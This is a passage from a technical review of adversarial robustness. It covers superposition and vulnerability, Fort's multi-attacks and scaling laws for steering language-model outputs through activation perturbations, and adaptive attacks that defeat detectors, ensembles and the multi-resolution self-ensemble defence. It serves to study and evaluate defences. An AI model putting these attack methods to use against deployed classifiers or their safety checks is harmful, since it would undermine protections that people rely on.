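On three other image sets, the correlation also fell as the layer widened, though less sharply where there were more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.80 at the narrowest setting and 0.33 at the widest, while ordinary accuracy stayed between 94% and 98%, so poor accuracy in the narrow networks doesn't explain the pattern.

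Some of the fall comes from the added dimensions, regardless of what the attack exploits. A random step that moves towards the target class has an average cosine of 0.64 with the predicted direction in a plane, but only 0.26 in ten dimensions. The correlation should fall in a similar way if the class directions are spread evenly. Still, 0.89 is well above what chance alignment would give in a plane.

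With ten dimensions, there is also little interference left to predict. Ten directions that are as far apart as possible have a pairwise cosine of −1/9, or about 0.11 in absolute value, which is close to the measured average of 0.12. If the directions were spaced perfectly evenly, an attack along w_t − w_s would leave all the other logits unchanged.

Yet the networks with almost no interference between classes were just as easy to fool. Based on the accuracies in the table, the attack overturned roughly 80% of correct predictions with the narrowest layer and 85% with the widest. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't just a side effect of low capacity, because accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images fell from 77.2% to 50.2% as the layer narrowed, while accuracy under attack hardly changed.

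But the same numbers are evidence against class interference as the main cause of vulnerability in these networks. Class interference seems to determine which logits move together more than whether the attack succeeds. Interference in earlier layers could still matter, and so could other causes. The attack budget used here also turns nearly all the networks' correct predictions into wrong ones, so a smaller budget might reveal a difference that this one hides.

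Overlap can also appear without a narrow layer. Training with stronger weight decay concentrated the activations of a 384-dimensional layer in fewer directions. The number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation fell from 29 at a weight decay of 0.1 to nine at 0.7 and six at 2.0, while the correlation between the profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.68 and then 0.79.

Stevinson and colleagues warn that standard regularisation may accidentally create vulnerabilities. However, their other experiments used a weight decay of 0.1, where the effect was weak, and for the weight-decay experiments they published the correlation but not the accuracy under attack. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation made linear classifiers harder to fool, so a higher correlation alone doesn't establish that weight decay made these networks more vulnerable.

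### Does adversarial training remove superposition?

If superposition makes a network vulnerable to attacks, training the network to resist them should reduce superposition. Elhage and colleagues found this in a brief experiment, but removing superposition completely required training against attacks whose norm was 80% of the input's.

Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the idea more thoroughly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and trained 30 toy networks on inputs ranging from dense to sparse. They added a little noise to each input to avoid gradient masking, then took a single gradient step 10% as long as the average input. As in the earlier experiment, networks with more superposition were more vulnerable.

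The one exception was that vulnerability dropped when the features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis don't explain the drop, but the ReLU may be responsible. In such a pair, activating one feature pushes the other's readout below zero, and the ReLU then sets it to zero. An attacker can still activate one feature to suppress its partner, but not to make the partner appear active.

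Networks trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks at the same input sparsity, and were less vulnerable. In the pair of networks examined closely, the average interference in the ordinary network was about twice that in the robust one. Attacks on the ordinary network activated many interfering features at once, while attacks on the robust one activated few. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the sparsity experiments because both networks learned from the same kind of data. Many of the robust networks were also more robust than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the pattern of overlaps probably matters as well as the total.

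For real images, Gorton and Lewis used versions of ResNet18 that other researchers had trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so they couldn't measure its superposition directly and used sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations by adding up a few directions from a large learned set. If many features overlap, a few directions should reconstruct the activations poorly. With the same number of directions allowed, the reconstruction error was consistently lower for the more robust networks.

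Adversarial training may teach a network to ignore many fine patterns, so that its activations vary in fewer ways. A few directions could then rebuild the activations more accurately, even if the remaining features overlapped as much as before. Gorton and Lewis could think of no reason for the improvement other than reduced superposition. They rescaled the activations to have a standard mean and spread, but this doesn't remove correlations between units.

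At the last stage of the network, a clean image activated 126 of the autoencoder's features on average, and a PGD image activated 351. This increase fits the idea that attacks work through many features at once, but images from the one-step FGSM attack activated only 128. Also, an autoencoder trained on ordinary activations may respond unpredictably to unusual ones.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different answer using another measure based on sparse autoencoders. They calculated each feature's share of the total activation and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares, which gives an effective number of features. Four equally active features count as 4, but if one has 97% of the activation and the others 1% each, they count as about 1.2. Dividing this effective number by the number of units in the layer gives the amount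 of superposition.

Adversarial training with PGD changed the number of effective features in networks of several sizes, on tasks with two to ten classes. The number as much as doubled in simple tasks and fell by up to 60% in ten-class tasks. The change also depended on network size. Single-layer networks with 8 hidden units lost effective features at every level of difficulty, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the number fell by up to half in the early layers and rose as much as fourfold in the deep layers.

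This contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition, but it doesn't rule out interference as a cause of vulnerability. Bereska and colleagues measured how evenly a network spreads its activation over features, which reveals little about the angles between those features. A layer with 512 units could go from 100 effective features to 400 with all of them still perpendicular. Bereska and colleagues caution that their counts depend on how well the autoencoder works and are meaningful mainly as comparisons.

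The reconstruction errors that Gorton and Lewis measured don't show the angles either, and the two ResNet-18 results come from different image sets. Gorton and Lewis could not vary the amount of superposition in a real network to see whether its robustness changed. The narrow-layer experiments varied superposition among the class directions at the output, and accuracy under attack hardly changed. No one has yet run the same test on the much larger number of features in earlier layers.

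## How many wrong predictions has one perturbation been made to produce?

The formula for the perturbation size needed to cause several errors applies to many images as well as to many features of one image. If one perturbation must change the prediction on n images, each image adds a constraint with its own gradient. These constraints are weak for a universal perturbation, since any wrong label counts. Fort (2023), in *Multi-attacks*, set a much stricter test, in which a single perturbation P, added to n different images, had to make the model assign each one to its own target class, picked at random beforehand.

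### A different target for every image

The search for P minimises the average loss over the batch:

L(P) = (1/n) Σ CE(f(Xᵢ + P), cᵢ*)

Here f(Xᵢ + P) is the network's logits on image i after the perturbation, and cᵢ* is that image's target class. CE is the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the target. It is 0.69 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. Each step moves P along the average of the images' gradients. The loss has no term that limits the size of P.

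Fort mostly attacked a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. The model has 1,000 output classes and takes 224 × 224 images with three colour channels, or 150,528 input values. The images were CIFAR-10 photographs, enlarged to fit. With batches of up to about 160 images, every image reached its target within 200 steps. Larger batches produced more successes in total, but some images never reached their targets.

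To test the effect of resolution, Fort shrank the image to r × r pixels, added a perturbation of the same resolution, and enlarged the result to 224 × 224. At higher resolutions, more images in a batch of 1,024 reached their targets, and the perturbations had a smaller ℓ∞ norm and about the same ℓ2 norm. Fort judged by eye that the number of successes grew in proportion to the logarithm of r. If so, doubling r quadruples the number of pixels but adds a fixed number of successes.

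The angles between gradients should matter here too. Two nearly identical images have nearly identical gradients, so a single perturbation affects both in nearly the same way, which makes it hard to send them to different classes. In a side experiment consistent with this, Fort started from 64 noisy copies of one image and gave each copy a random target. With little noise, a single perturbation couldn't send the copies to different classes. They became as easy to attack as 64 separate images only when the noise was strong enough that the network no longer made its original prediction.

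A network trained on random labels was easier to attack. Fort trained one ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels and another with shuffled labels, which a large network can fit only by memorising the images. In a batch of 128, more images reached their targets on the second network, and with smaller perturbations. Memorising forces the network to draw boundaries between images that look alike, which could make the gradients steeper or more varied. Either would help the attacker, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

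Fort trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and combined them into ensembles by averaging their logits. With more networks in the ensemble, a single perturbation produced fewer of the intended wrong predictions.

Images of pure noise were as easy to attack as photographs. Since noise has no true class, the experiment measures how freely an attacker can control a network's output, which is a broader question than whether the network has adversarial examples.

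### Does this imply 10¹⁰⁰ regions around each image?

"Multi-attacks" uses these results to estimate how many separate regions of confident prediction surround an image. Let C be the number of classes and N the number of regions.

1. Take a perturbation that moves every one of the n images into a region where the network confidently predicts some class.
2. If those classes are effectively random, each image lands in its target class with probability 1/C, and all n do so with probability (1/C)ⁿ.
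3. With N regions to choose from, the attacker can expect to succeed if N(1/C)ⁿ is at least 1.
4. The largest batch is therefore n_max ≈ log N / log C, which gives N ≈ C^n_max.

For C = 1,000 and n_max = 100, N is about 10³⁰⁰. Fort gives the estimate as 10^O(100), meaning an exponent in the hundreds, and concludes that no defence could train on every region.

The third step doesn't hold in general, because it treats each region around an image as a single try. A region contains many perturbations, and two that move the first image into the same region can move the second image into different ones. Suppose there are two classes and 100 images, each with one flat boundary nearby, and all 100 boundaries are perpendicular to each other. The attacker can choose a side for each image separately, so any of the 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10³⁰ combinations of labels can be produced by a single perturbation. The formula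 would then give 10³⁰ regions around each image, but there are only two.

The same thing can happen with 1,000 classes. If the network were linear near each image, there would be at most 1,000 regions around it, one per class, and choosing freely among them would mean controlling 999 differences between logits. If the perturbation could be any size and the gradients were all linearly independent, an attacker with 150,528 inputs to change could do this for 150 images at once. This is close to 160, but probably by coincidence, since the real network isn't linear and the figure of 160 depends on the number of search steps. C^n_max counts combinations of predictions across the whole batch, so it can be enormous even if each image has few regions around it.

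Fort has more direct evidence that the boundaries around a single image are complicated. Two perturbations, P_x and P_y, define a plane through an image X, consisting of the points X + αP_x + βP_y. Fort optimised the pair so that the predicted classes at 288 points on this plane formed a picture, with "AGI" spelled in "laptop" and a tortoise drawn in "turtle" on a background of "daisy". In a linear classifier, each class would fill a single convex patch of the plane, which can't form three separate letters. The boundaries must therefore bend a great deal, but 288 points are far too few to show that there are anything like 10¹⁰⁰ regions.

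The number of successes in a batch of 1,024 may overstate how many images an attacker could handle if all of them had to succeed, because the search can lower the average loss by concentrating on the easier images. Fort acknowledges this. The problem affects the resolution results but not the figure of 160, where every image succeeded. That figure could be too low, because the search keeps working on images that have already reached their targets.

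A bigger limitation is the size of the perturbations. Even at high resolution, their ℓ∞ norm was "still pretty large compared to the standard 8/255", although Fort calls them small.

### How control scales in language models

An image classifier has a fixed and fairly small number of outputs. To study much larger outputs, Fort turned to language models later in 2023, in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each one into an activation vector of d numbers. Fort measured how many output tokens a change to these vectors could determine exactly. The target texts were random tokens, so the model's knowledge of language was little help in producing them. The results followed a simple law:

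t_max = κfa/n

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| a | Number of input tokens whose vectors may change |
| f | Fraction of each vector's dimensions that may change |
| n | Number of different contexts in which the same change must produce a different target text |
| t_max | Length of each target text, in tokens, at which the success rate falls to 50% |
| κ | The model's "attack multiplier", the number of output tokens controlled per input token |

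For Pythia-1.4B, an openly available model with 1.4 billion parameters, κ was about 128, so an attacker who controls one whole vector can determine about 128 output tokens. If only half the dimensions may change, and the same change has to work in four contexts, then t_max = 128 × ½ × 1 ÷ 4 = 16 tokens per context, or 64 in total. Fort tried 12 combinations of a, f and n on this model, and the results all fell close to the predicted line.

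To compare models, Fort converted both sides to bits. The input has dp bits per token, where p is the precision of each number (16 bits here). Choosing one output token from a vocabulary of V takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed per output bit, which Fort calls the attack resistance, is

χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

Pythia-1.4B has activation dimension d = 2,048 and vocabulary size V = 50,304. At 16 bits per dimension, one activation vector holds 2,048 × 16 = 32,768 bits. The 128.4 tokens it controls carry log₂ V ≈ 15.6 bits each, or about 2,005 bits in total, so χ, the ratio of the two totals, is about 16.3.

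| Model | Parameters | Dimensions (d) | Output tokens per input token (κ) | Input bits per output bit (χ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 33 million | 768 | 27.2 | 28.9 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 512 | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 768 | 36.2 | 21.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 410 million | 1,024 | 70.1 | 15.0 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 42.8 | 49.0 |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78.4 | 26.8 |
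| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128.4 | 16.3 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 104.9 | 25.0 |

Fort describes χ in the abstract as remarkably constant, at about 16 to 25 bits for models spanning two orders of magnitude in size. The Pythia models fit that range, except for Pythia-410M, which is slightly below it, but the other three models have values between 27 and 49 bits. Across all eight models, χ varies by a factor of 3.3, which is still modest given that the largest model has 85 times as many parameters as the smallest.

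The dimensions don't explain all of the variation. Phi-1 and Pythia-1.4B have equally long vectors and nearly the same vocabulary size, yet κ is three times as high for Pythia-1.4B. Pythia-2.8B has longer vectors than Pythia-1.4B and a lower κ. The number of bits also depends on the assumption that the model uses all 16 bits of each number, which Fort doubts. If it used only eight, every χ in the table would be half as large.

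### The dimension-mismatch hypothesis

Fort proposes that neural networks are vulnerable because the input space an attacker controls has far more dimensions than the output space. Three regions typically meet at a corner in a plane, and D + 1 regions can meet at a point in D dimensions. With 3,072 inputs, all ten classes can therefore easily border one another close to any image. If the classes greatly outnumbered the dimensions, most pairs of classes would have no shared border nearby, and an attacker would have trouble reaching a chosen class.

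The linear law supports part of this, since the amount of output an attacker can determine grows in proportion to the number of dimensions the attacker controls. A comparison with ordinary text input also supports it. In Pythia-70M, choosing an input token gives an attacker about 500 times fewer bits than setting its vector, so the theory predicts that each input token will control about 500 times fewer output tokens. Each one controlled 0.12 output tokens instead of 24, or about 200 times fewer. The prediction was off by a factor of 2.6, which is fairly close for such a simple theory.

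But control can also change when the dimensions don't. In Pythia-70M, κ stayed constant with up to about 100 tokens of unrelated text between the altered vector and the target text, but fell to about 8 with 2,000 tokens in between.

The linear law also doesn't explain why a *small* change is enough to fool a model. Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem had a large mismatch between the number of inputs (10,000) and classes (two), but no adversarial examples. The mismatch is also the same for all CIFAR-10 classifiers, yet among those Salvatore and colleagues compared, accuracy under attack ranges from 0% to more than 70%.

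Fort co-authored that 2026 paper, which argues that the critical quantity is the dimension of the region a network assigns to a class, which training can change, rather than the dimension of the input. The region's dimension was about 250 in the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 3,060 in an ordinary one. In an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the regions spanned over 130,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions.

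### Measurements since 2023

A limited search found no direct replication of the multi-attack experiments from 2025 or 2026. The activation law has a close parallel in research on text compression. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) measured how much text an unchanged language model can reproduce from one learned input vector. It counted a text as stored if the model got more than 99% of its tokens right, whereas Fort's criterion was a 50% success rate.

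On random words, one vector stored 65 tokens for Pythia-160M, 72 for Pythia-410M and 139 for Pythia-1.4B. Fort's figures for the same models on random tokens were 36, 70 and 128. Random words are somewhat easier because the pieces of a word help predict each other, so the agreement is good for two studies with different aims. In both studies, Pythia-2.8B did worse than Pythia-1.4B.

Kuratov and colleagues confirmed that capacity grows almost linearly with the number of vectors. Llama-3.2-1B stored 512 tokens of a book in one vector and 7,168 in 16, which is seven-eighths of what exact proportionality would give. But the ratio of input bits to output bits varies between model families. Llama-3.2-1B and Pythia-1.4B both have 2,048 dimensions, but one vector added 295 correct random-word tokens for Llama and 144 for Pythia. By Fort's formula, this is about 6.5 input bits per output bit for Llama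 and 14.5 for Pythia. The newer models in the comparison generally used more of their capacity, which Kuratov and colleagues attribute to better training.

Their results also show that the vector's capacity is better measured by how much it reduces the model's uncertainty than by how many tokens it stores. With Llama-3.1-8B, the vector stored 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose but only 792 of random words, yet it reduced uncertainty by nearly the same amount, about 4,900 and 4,500 bits. Tokens that the model would probably have predicted anyway use little of the capacity, much as very easy errors add almost nothing to the length of a perturbation that must cause several errors.

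In *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) obtained hundreds of correct tokens from two learned vectors in one pass through the model. Many different vectors produced the same text, and these formed connected regions in the space of possible vectors. This is some evidence against the space being made up of countless scattered pockets, although the paper studied freely learned vectors rather than small changes to existing ones.

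### What a small budget would allow

In both Fort's law and the linear derivation, the attacker's demands share a limited resource. In the law, n·t_max is fixed by κfa, so an attacker who has to satisfy eight contexts can control only an eighth as much text in each. In the derivation, requiring n independent errors divides the number of usable perpendicular directions by n.

The derivation, however, fixes the length of the perturbation, and the number of dimensions only sets an upper limit on how many independent demands there can be. Fort fixed the number of dimensions and let the perturbation grow, so the experiments give evidence about that upper limit but don't test whether meeting n demands takes a perturbation √n times as large.

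The linear account predicts how many images a multi-attack can cover under an ℓ∞ budget. Suppose the gradients for n images are unrelated, similar in size and spread over all the pixels. Their sum then has a cosine of about 1/√n with each of them, so a sign step along the sum moves each image towards its target about 1/√n times as far as a step of the same size made for that image alone. A budget k times what one image needs should therefore be enough for about k² images. For example, if a targeted attack on one image needs 1/255, a budget of 8/255 should cover about 64 images, or fewer if many of the gradients conflict.

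Neither of Fort's studies tests this, and the second lists size-limited perturbations as future work. The closest evidence comes from an older paper, *Double Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020). Benz, Zhang and colleagues looked for a single perturbation that would make a model classify images of one class as a chosen target class, without changing its predictions for images of other classes. They used a fixed ℓ∞ limit of 15/255, nearly twice the usual one. On ImageNet, the perturbation caused about 75% of the source-class images to be classified as the target, along with about 16% of the other images.

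The requirement to leave predictions for other classes unchanged conflicted with the attack. When Benz and colleagues removed this requirement, nearly all images of the source class were classified as the target class, but so were 74.5% of images from other classes. When they gave it ten times its normal weight, the attack on the source class failed completely.

Adding source classes lowered the success rate only slightly as long as they shared a target. With three source classes, it was still roughly 67–70%. This is consistent with related gradients, since all three classes require raising the same logit. When the source classes had different targets, as in Fort's experiments, Benz and colleagues reported only "limited success" in preliminary tests and gave no figures. Their task was harder in one way, because the perturbation had to work on images not used in the search, whereas Fort's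 had to work only on the images in the batch.

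## Does checking many features make a model harder to fool?

When the size of a perturbation is limited, each extra condition it must meet can make an attack harder. Many defences try to exploit this by adding checks to a model, so that one perturbation has to fool several detectors, layers, image scales or networks at once.

Suppose a model adds one check that is as hard to fool as the original classifier. If the gradients of the check and the classifier are perpendicular, the formula for correlated demands gives a smallest working perturbation that is 41% longer in ℓ2 than the one needed to fool the classifier alone. The increase is smaller if the gradients partly align.

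The rule for combining the checks matters too. If a detector can reject an image by itself, the attacker has to fool both it and the classifier. But if three networks vote, the attacker needs to fool only two. If the networks average their logits, the attacker needs to move only the average, and can concentrate on the network whose logits are easiest to move a long way.

### Detectors added to a classifier

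Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, re-tested ten detectors from seven papers. Some were extra networks trained to tell attacked images from ordinary ones. Others looked for unusual statistics in the pixels or hidden layers, or checked whether the prediction survived blurring or random changes to the network.

They first used a stronger attack than most of the original tests had, with an attacker who didn't know about the detector. They then assumed an attacker who knew the detector and searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled both the detector and the classifier at once. These are the results for four of the ten detectors.

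| Detector | Simple attacks detected | Stronger attack detected (attacker unaware) | ℓ2 length needed without detector → with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | Nearly 100% | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | Nearly 100% | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
| Detector reading an inner layer, CIFAR-10 | 99% | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Disagreement between random versions of the network, MNIST | 96% | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |

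Despite a detection rate of 98%, an attacker who took the detector into account needed a perturbation only 10–13% longer. An independent check as hard to fool as the classifier would be expected to add 41%. Either the detectors' gradients overlapped with the classifier's or the detectors were easy to fool, and we can't tell which from the lengths alone. The inner-layer detector added 34%, which is close to that 41%.

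The detector based on random versions of the network did best. It runs the image through the network repeatedly, switching off different random units each time (dropout), and rejects the image if the predictions vary too much. So the attacker needs a perturbation that works on many versions of the network, which is close to having to fool many features at once. The perturbation had to be 1.8 times as long on MNIST and about five times as long on CIFAR-10 as without the detector. Carlini and Wagner considered this the only one of the ten detectors that they hadn't completely broken.

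Even so, their attack succeeded 98% of the time. The CIFAR-10 perturbations were still invisible after a fivefold increase in length. Their average length was 1.1, or about 5/255 per input value if spread evenly.

Some detectors depended on peculiarities of the data. One measured how typical the last hidden layer's activations were for the predicted class. On MNIST it raised the required perturbation length from 2.05 to 3.81, but on CIFAR-10 it was useless because 80% of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the original images.

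Adding checks can also cause more false alarms. One of the ten detectors tested a network's layers in turn and accepted an image only if it passed every test. Its designers reported that the first test caught 80% of attacks on ImageNet without false alarms. When Carlini and Wagner tried the detector against the stronger attack on MNIST, the first test caught 62%, with a 37% false alarm rate, and the full sequence rejected 92% of ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 98%. Accurate tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Twenty independent tests that each reject 1% of ordinary images would together reject about 18%.

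### Ensembles of different networks

Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Ensembles with Diversity Training*, applied the geometric argument to ensembles. They penalized aligned gradients during training, hoping to shrink the set of perturbations that fool all the networks. The method was meant to defend against transferred attacks, where the attacker has no access to the ensemble, and they made no claim about attackers who have access.

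Gradients that are perpendicular at the image can also turn towards each other before the end of the step. *LOTOS* (2024), a paper on robust ensembles, reports that work from 2021 proposed also making the gradients change more slowly with the input, and that this outperformed earlier methods.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested thirteen defences, including three ensembles, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. None of the ensembles penalised aligned gradients, so these results are only indirect evidence about that penalty.

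| Ensemble, tested on CIFAR-10 | Claimed accuracy under attack | Accuracy in the re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse wrong-class predictions (ADP) | 48.4% (ε = 0.01) | 0% (ε = 0.01) |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% (ε = 0.031) | Under 5% (ε = 0.031) |
| Mixed numerical precision (EMPIR) | 13.5% (ε = 0.1) | 1.5% (ε = 0.031) |

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (Pang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduced ADP. Its three networks are trained to predict the correct class but to divide the remaining probability differently among the wrong classes. Given a picture of a dog, one network might rank "cat" second and another "horse". An ordinary ensemble of three networks was only 23.4% accurate under the same attack, so the claimed improvement was large.

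*Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) distinguishes this kind of diversity from differences between gradients. The distinction matters because an untargeted attack only has to stop the networks from predicting "dog", and one direction could lower the "dog" score in all three even if each would then predict a different class. Pang and colleagues found that perturbations made on one network fooled the others less often. But those perturbations weren't optimized to fool the others, so their failure is little evidence about whether another perturbation could fool all three.

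The 48.4% accuracy was measured against an attack that stopped too early. PGD started at a random point within the budget and took ten steps of ε/10, which could move each pixel only halfway across its allowed range. With more and larger steps, accuracy fell to 10%, and further attempts, including a different type of attack, reduced it to zero.

In the ensemble based on error-correcting codes, each network makes a different binary classification, and their combined outputs identify the class even if a few are wrong. Its designers reported nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5 and took the fall in accuracy as ε increased as evidence of real robustness. Tramèr and colleagues concluded the opposite, because at ε = 0.5 an attacker can turn every image the same shade of grey, which limits any classifier to 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. The attack must therefore have been failing for another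 reason, which turned out to be numerical instability in the code that combined the networks' outputs.

EMPIR takes a majority vote among three networks that store numbers with different precision. Its accuracy in the re-evaluation was lower even though the budget was less than a third as large.

Making gradients perpendicular also can't add much protection with just three networks. If ADP had made their gradients exactly perpendicular, fooling all three would have taken an ℓ2 step only 1.73 times as long as fooling one.

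### Inner layers that still give the right answer

A single network can act as an ensemble if its layers respond to different perturbations. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) tested this in *Ensemble everything everywhere* on a ResNet152 they had adapted to CIFAR-10. They attached a linear classifier, or probe, to each layer and trained it to predict the image's class from that layer's activations.

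An attack on the network's final output with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 made the final prediction wrong, but probes on most of the earlier layers usually still gave the correct class. The probability of the attacker's target class rose only in the last few layers. Similarly, an attack on an early, middle or late layer cut accuracy at that layer to zero, but mainly affected layers in the same part of the network.

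To use these differences, Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined the probes with a rule called CrossMax.

1. For each layer, subtract its highest logit from all its logits, so that a layer can't dominate by producing large numbers.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it, so that one enthusiastic layer can't decide the result.
3. Give each class its third-highest score across the layers, and predict the class with the highest result.

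Suppose four of five probes give "dog" a logit of 3 and "car" 0, while an attack has made the fifth give "dog" 0 and "car" 20. The average favours "car" by 4 to 2.4. After step 1, the first four probes have 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", and the fifth has −20 and 0. Step 2 changes nothing because each class's highest score is already 0. The third-highest scores are 0 for "dog" and −3 for "car", so CrossMax predicts "dog". The attacker has to change at least three of the five probes' predictions.

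The defence also shrinks the image to 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, enlarges the copies again, adds random noise and shifts, and gives the network all the copies together with the full-size version. Fort and Lakshminarayanan got their strongest results by combining three complete models of this kind.

Without adversarial training, they reported 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255. For a single model, adding the layer checks to the multi-scale input raised accuracy from 41% to 53% on CIFAR-10 and from 25% to 46% on CIFAR-100.

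### The re-evaluation, and a correction to it

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained their own copies with the public code because the strongest models were not available. They tested on 100 images from each dataset with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 88.9% | 64.1% |
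| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Accuracy under attacks designed for this defence | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The first version of the re-evaluation wrongly reported accuracy near zero. Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that the attack had measured each round's perturbation budget from the previous round's output instead of the original image, so the perturbation could grow to 160/255 over 20 rounds. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged the bug, and the table gives their corrected figures.

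Fort also reported a preliminary accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version that used all 54 layers. This is compatible with the 13.6%, because the models differed and a sample of 100 images leaves several percentage points of uncertainty. In both results the defence retains some robustness, but much less than the original 48%.

Fort also objected that some successful attacks had changed what people saw. At a lecture, the audience mostly agreed with the model that an attacked image of a house showed a road and an attacked image of the sea showed a mountain. If the true class has changed, the image isn't an adversarial example. But the audience saw only two images, with a short list of possible answers, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their perturbations were interpretable.

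### Hidden gradients and shared directions

Gradient masking explains much of the gap between 61.8% and 10.9%. Rounding the four-pixel classifier's margin to one decimal place gives a simple example. The rounded margin is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The classifier would appear perfectly robust to PGD, but the earlier perturbation of 0.1 per pixel would still change its prediction.

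In the multi-scale defence, the random noise made the loss jump from one evaluation to the next. CrossMax added to the difficulty by making each class's final score depend on only one or two layers at a time. The gradient therefore contains almost no information about the other layers, and after a small step the score may depend on a different layer. Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this as a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". They thought it very unlikely that CrossMax was masking gradients, but these shifts can make adversarial perturbations harder to find without removing any of them.

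Zhang and colleagues confirmed the masking in two ways. First, they altered a copy of the model so that every image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and the original attack found it only 60% of the time. Second, they made perturbations on a version that averaged the layers' logits and applied them to the full defence. This lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy to 32.6%, compared with 54.0% when they ran PGD directly on the full defence, so the direct attack had missed perturbations that worked.

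The observation about the inner layers can still be correct. But an attack on the last layer doesn't need to change the middle layers, so their correct answers don't show that changing them all would take a large perturbation. Fort and Lakshminarayanan found roughly three groups of layers. If those groups were independent and equally hard to fool, fooling all three would take a perturbation only about 1.7 times as large. In an ordinary network without the multi-scale input, the final layer lost nearly all its accuracy at about 3/255. A limit of 8/255 is 2.7 times that, which by the linear estimate is enough to meet about seven unrelated requirements at once.

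Checks also tend to be sensitive to the same directions. Networks trained on the same images can learn the same non-robust features, and each layer of a network depends on the layers before it. A detector is usually a neural network too, with the same weakness as the classifier it protects. Adding such checks increases the number of conditions an attack must meet much faster than it increases the difficulty of the attack.

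### What adversarial training achieves

Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from the images without adding checks. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017. Fort and Lakshminarayanan report that by August 2024 the best models in RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had reached 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

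The CIFAR-10 record has probably changed little since. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) lists a WideResNet-94-16 by Bartoldson and colleagues in first place. *VanillaBench* (July 2026) counts 98 CIFAR-10 models in the ranking for this budget, all published between 2018 and 2024. A limited search found no comparable current figure for ImageNet.

Even the record network fails on more than a quarter of these small images, so adversarial training hasn't solved the problem. But Zhang and colleagues note that it is the notable exception among defences supported only by experiments, nearly all of which stronger attacks have later broken. (Some other methods prove a limit on what any attack can do.)

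Fort and Lakshminarayanan also claimed 78% on CIFAR-10 after adding light adversarial training to their defence, which would have beaten the record. They tested only 128 images, so the standard error is almost four percentage points, nearly as large as the lead. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test the adversarially trained version because neither the models nor their training code was public, but AutoAttack had greatly overestimated the robustness of the version they did test.

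Tramèr and colleagues found that many combinations of adversarial training with another defence were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the added defence hides gradients, the attack used in training finds only weak adversarial examples, so the network doesn't learn to resist stronger ones.

### What a fair test has to measure

A test of a multi-feature defence has to look for perturbations that fool all the checks at once. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how the defence works. They also recommend scoring each image by the attack that does best against it. Two attacks might each leave 50% accuracy, but if they succeed on different halves of the images, the defence's real accuracy is zero.

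An attack might fail only because its search is poor, so the tester also has to test the attack. Accuracy should fall to chance when the perturbation budget is large enough to erase the image, and it should level off as the search runs longer. The attack should also find adversarial examples the tester has planted. After the error in their first version, Zhang and colleagues saved the perturbed images and used a separate program to evaluate them against the original data. This check would have caught the oversized perturbations.

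Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the share of attacks a detector catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary images. They also advise testing on more than MNIST, where several detectors looked much better than they did on CIFAR-10.

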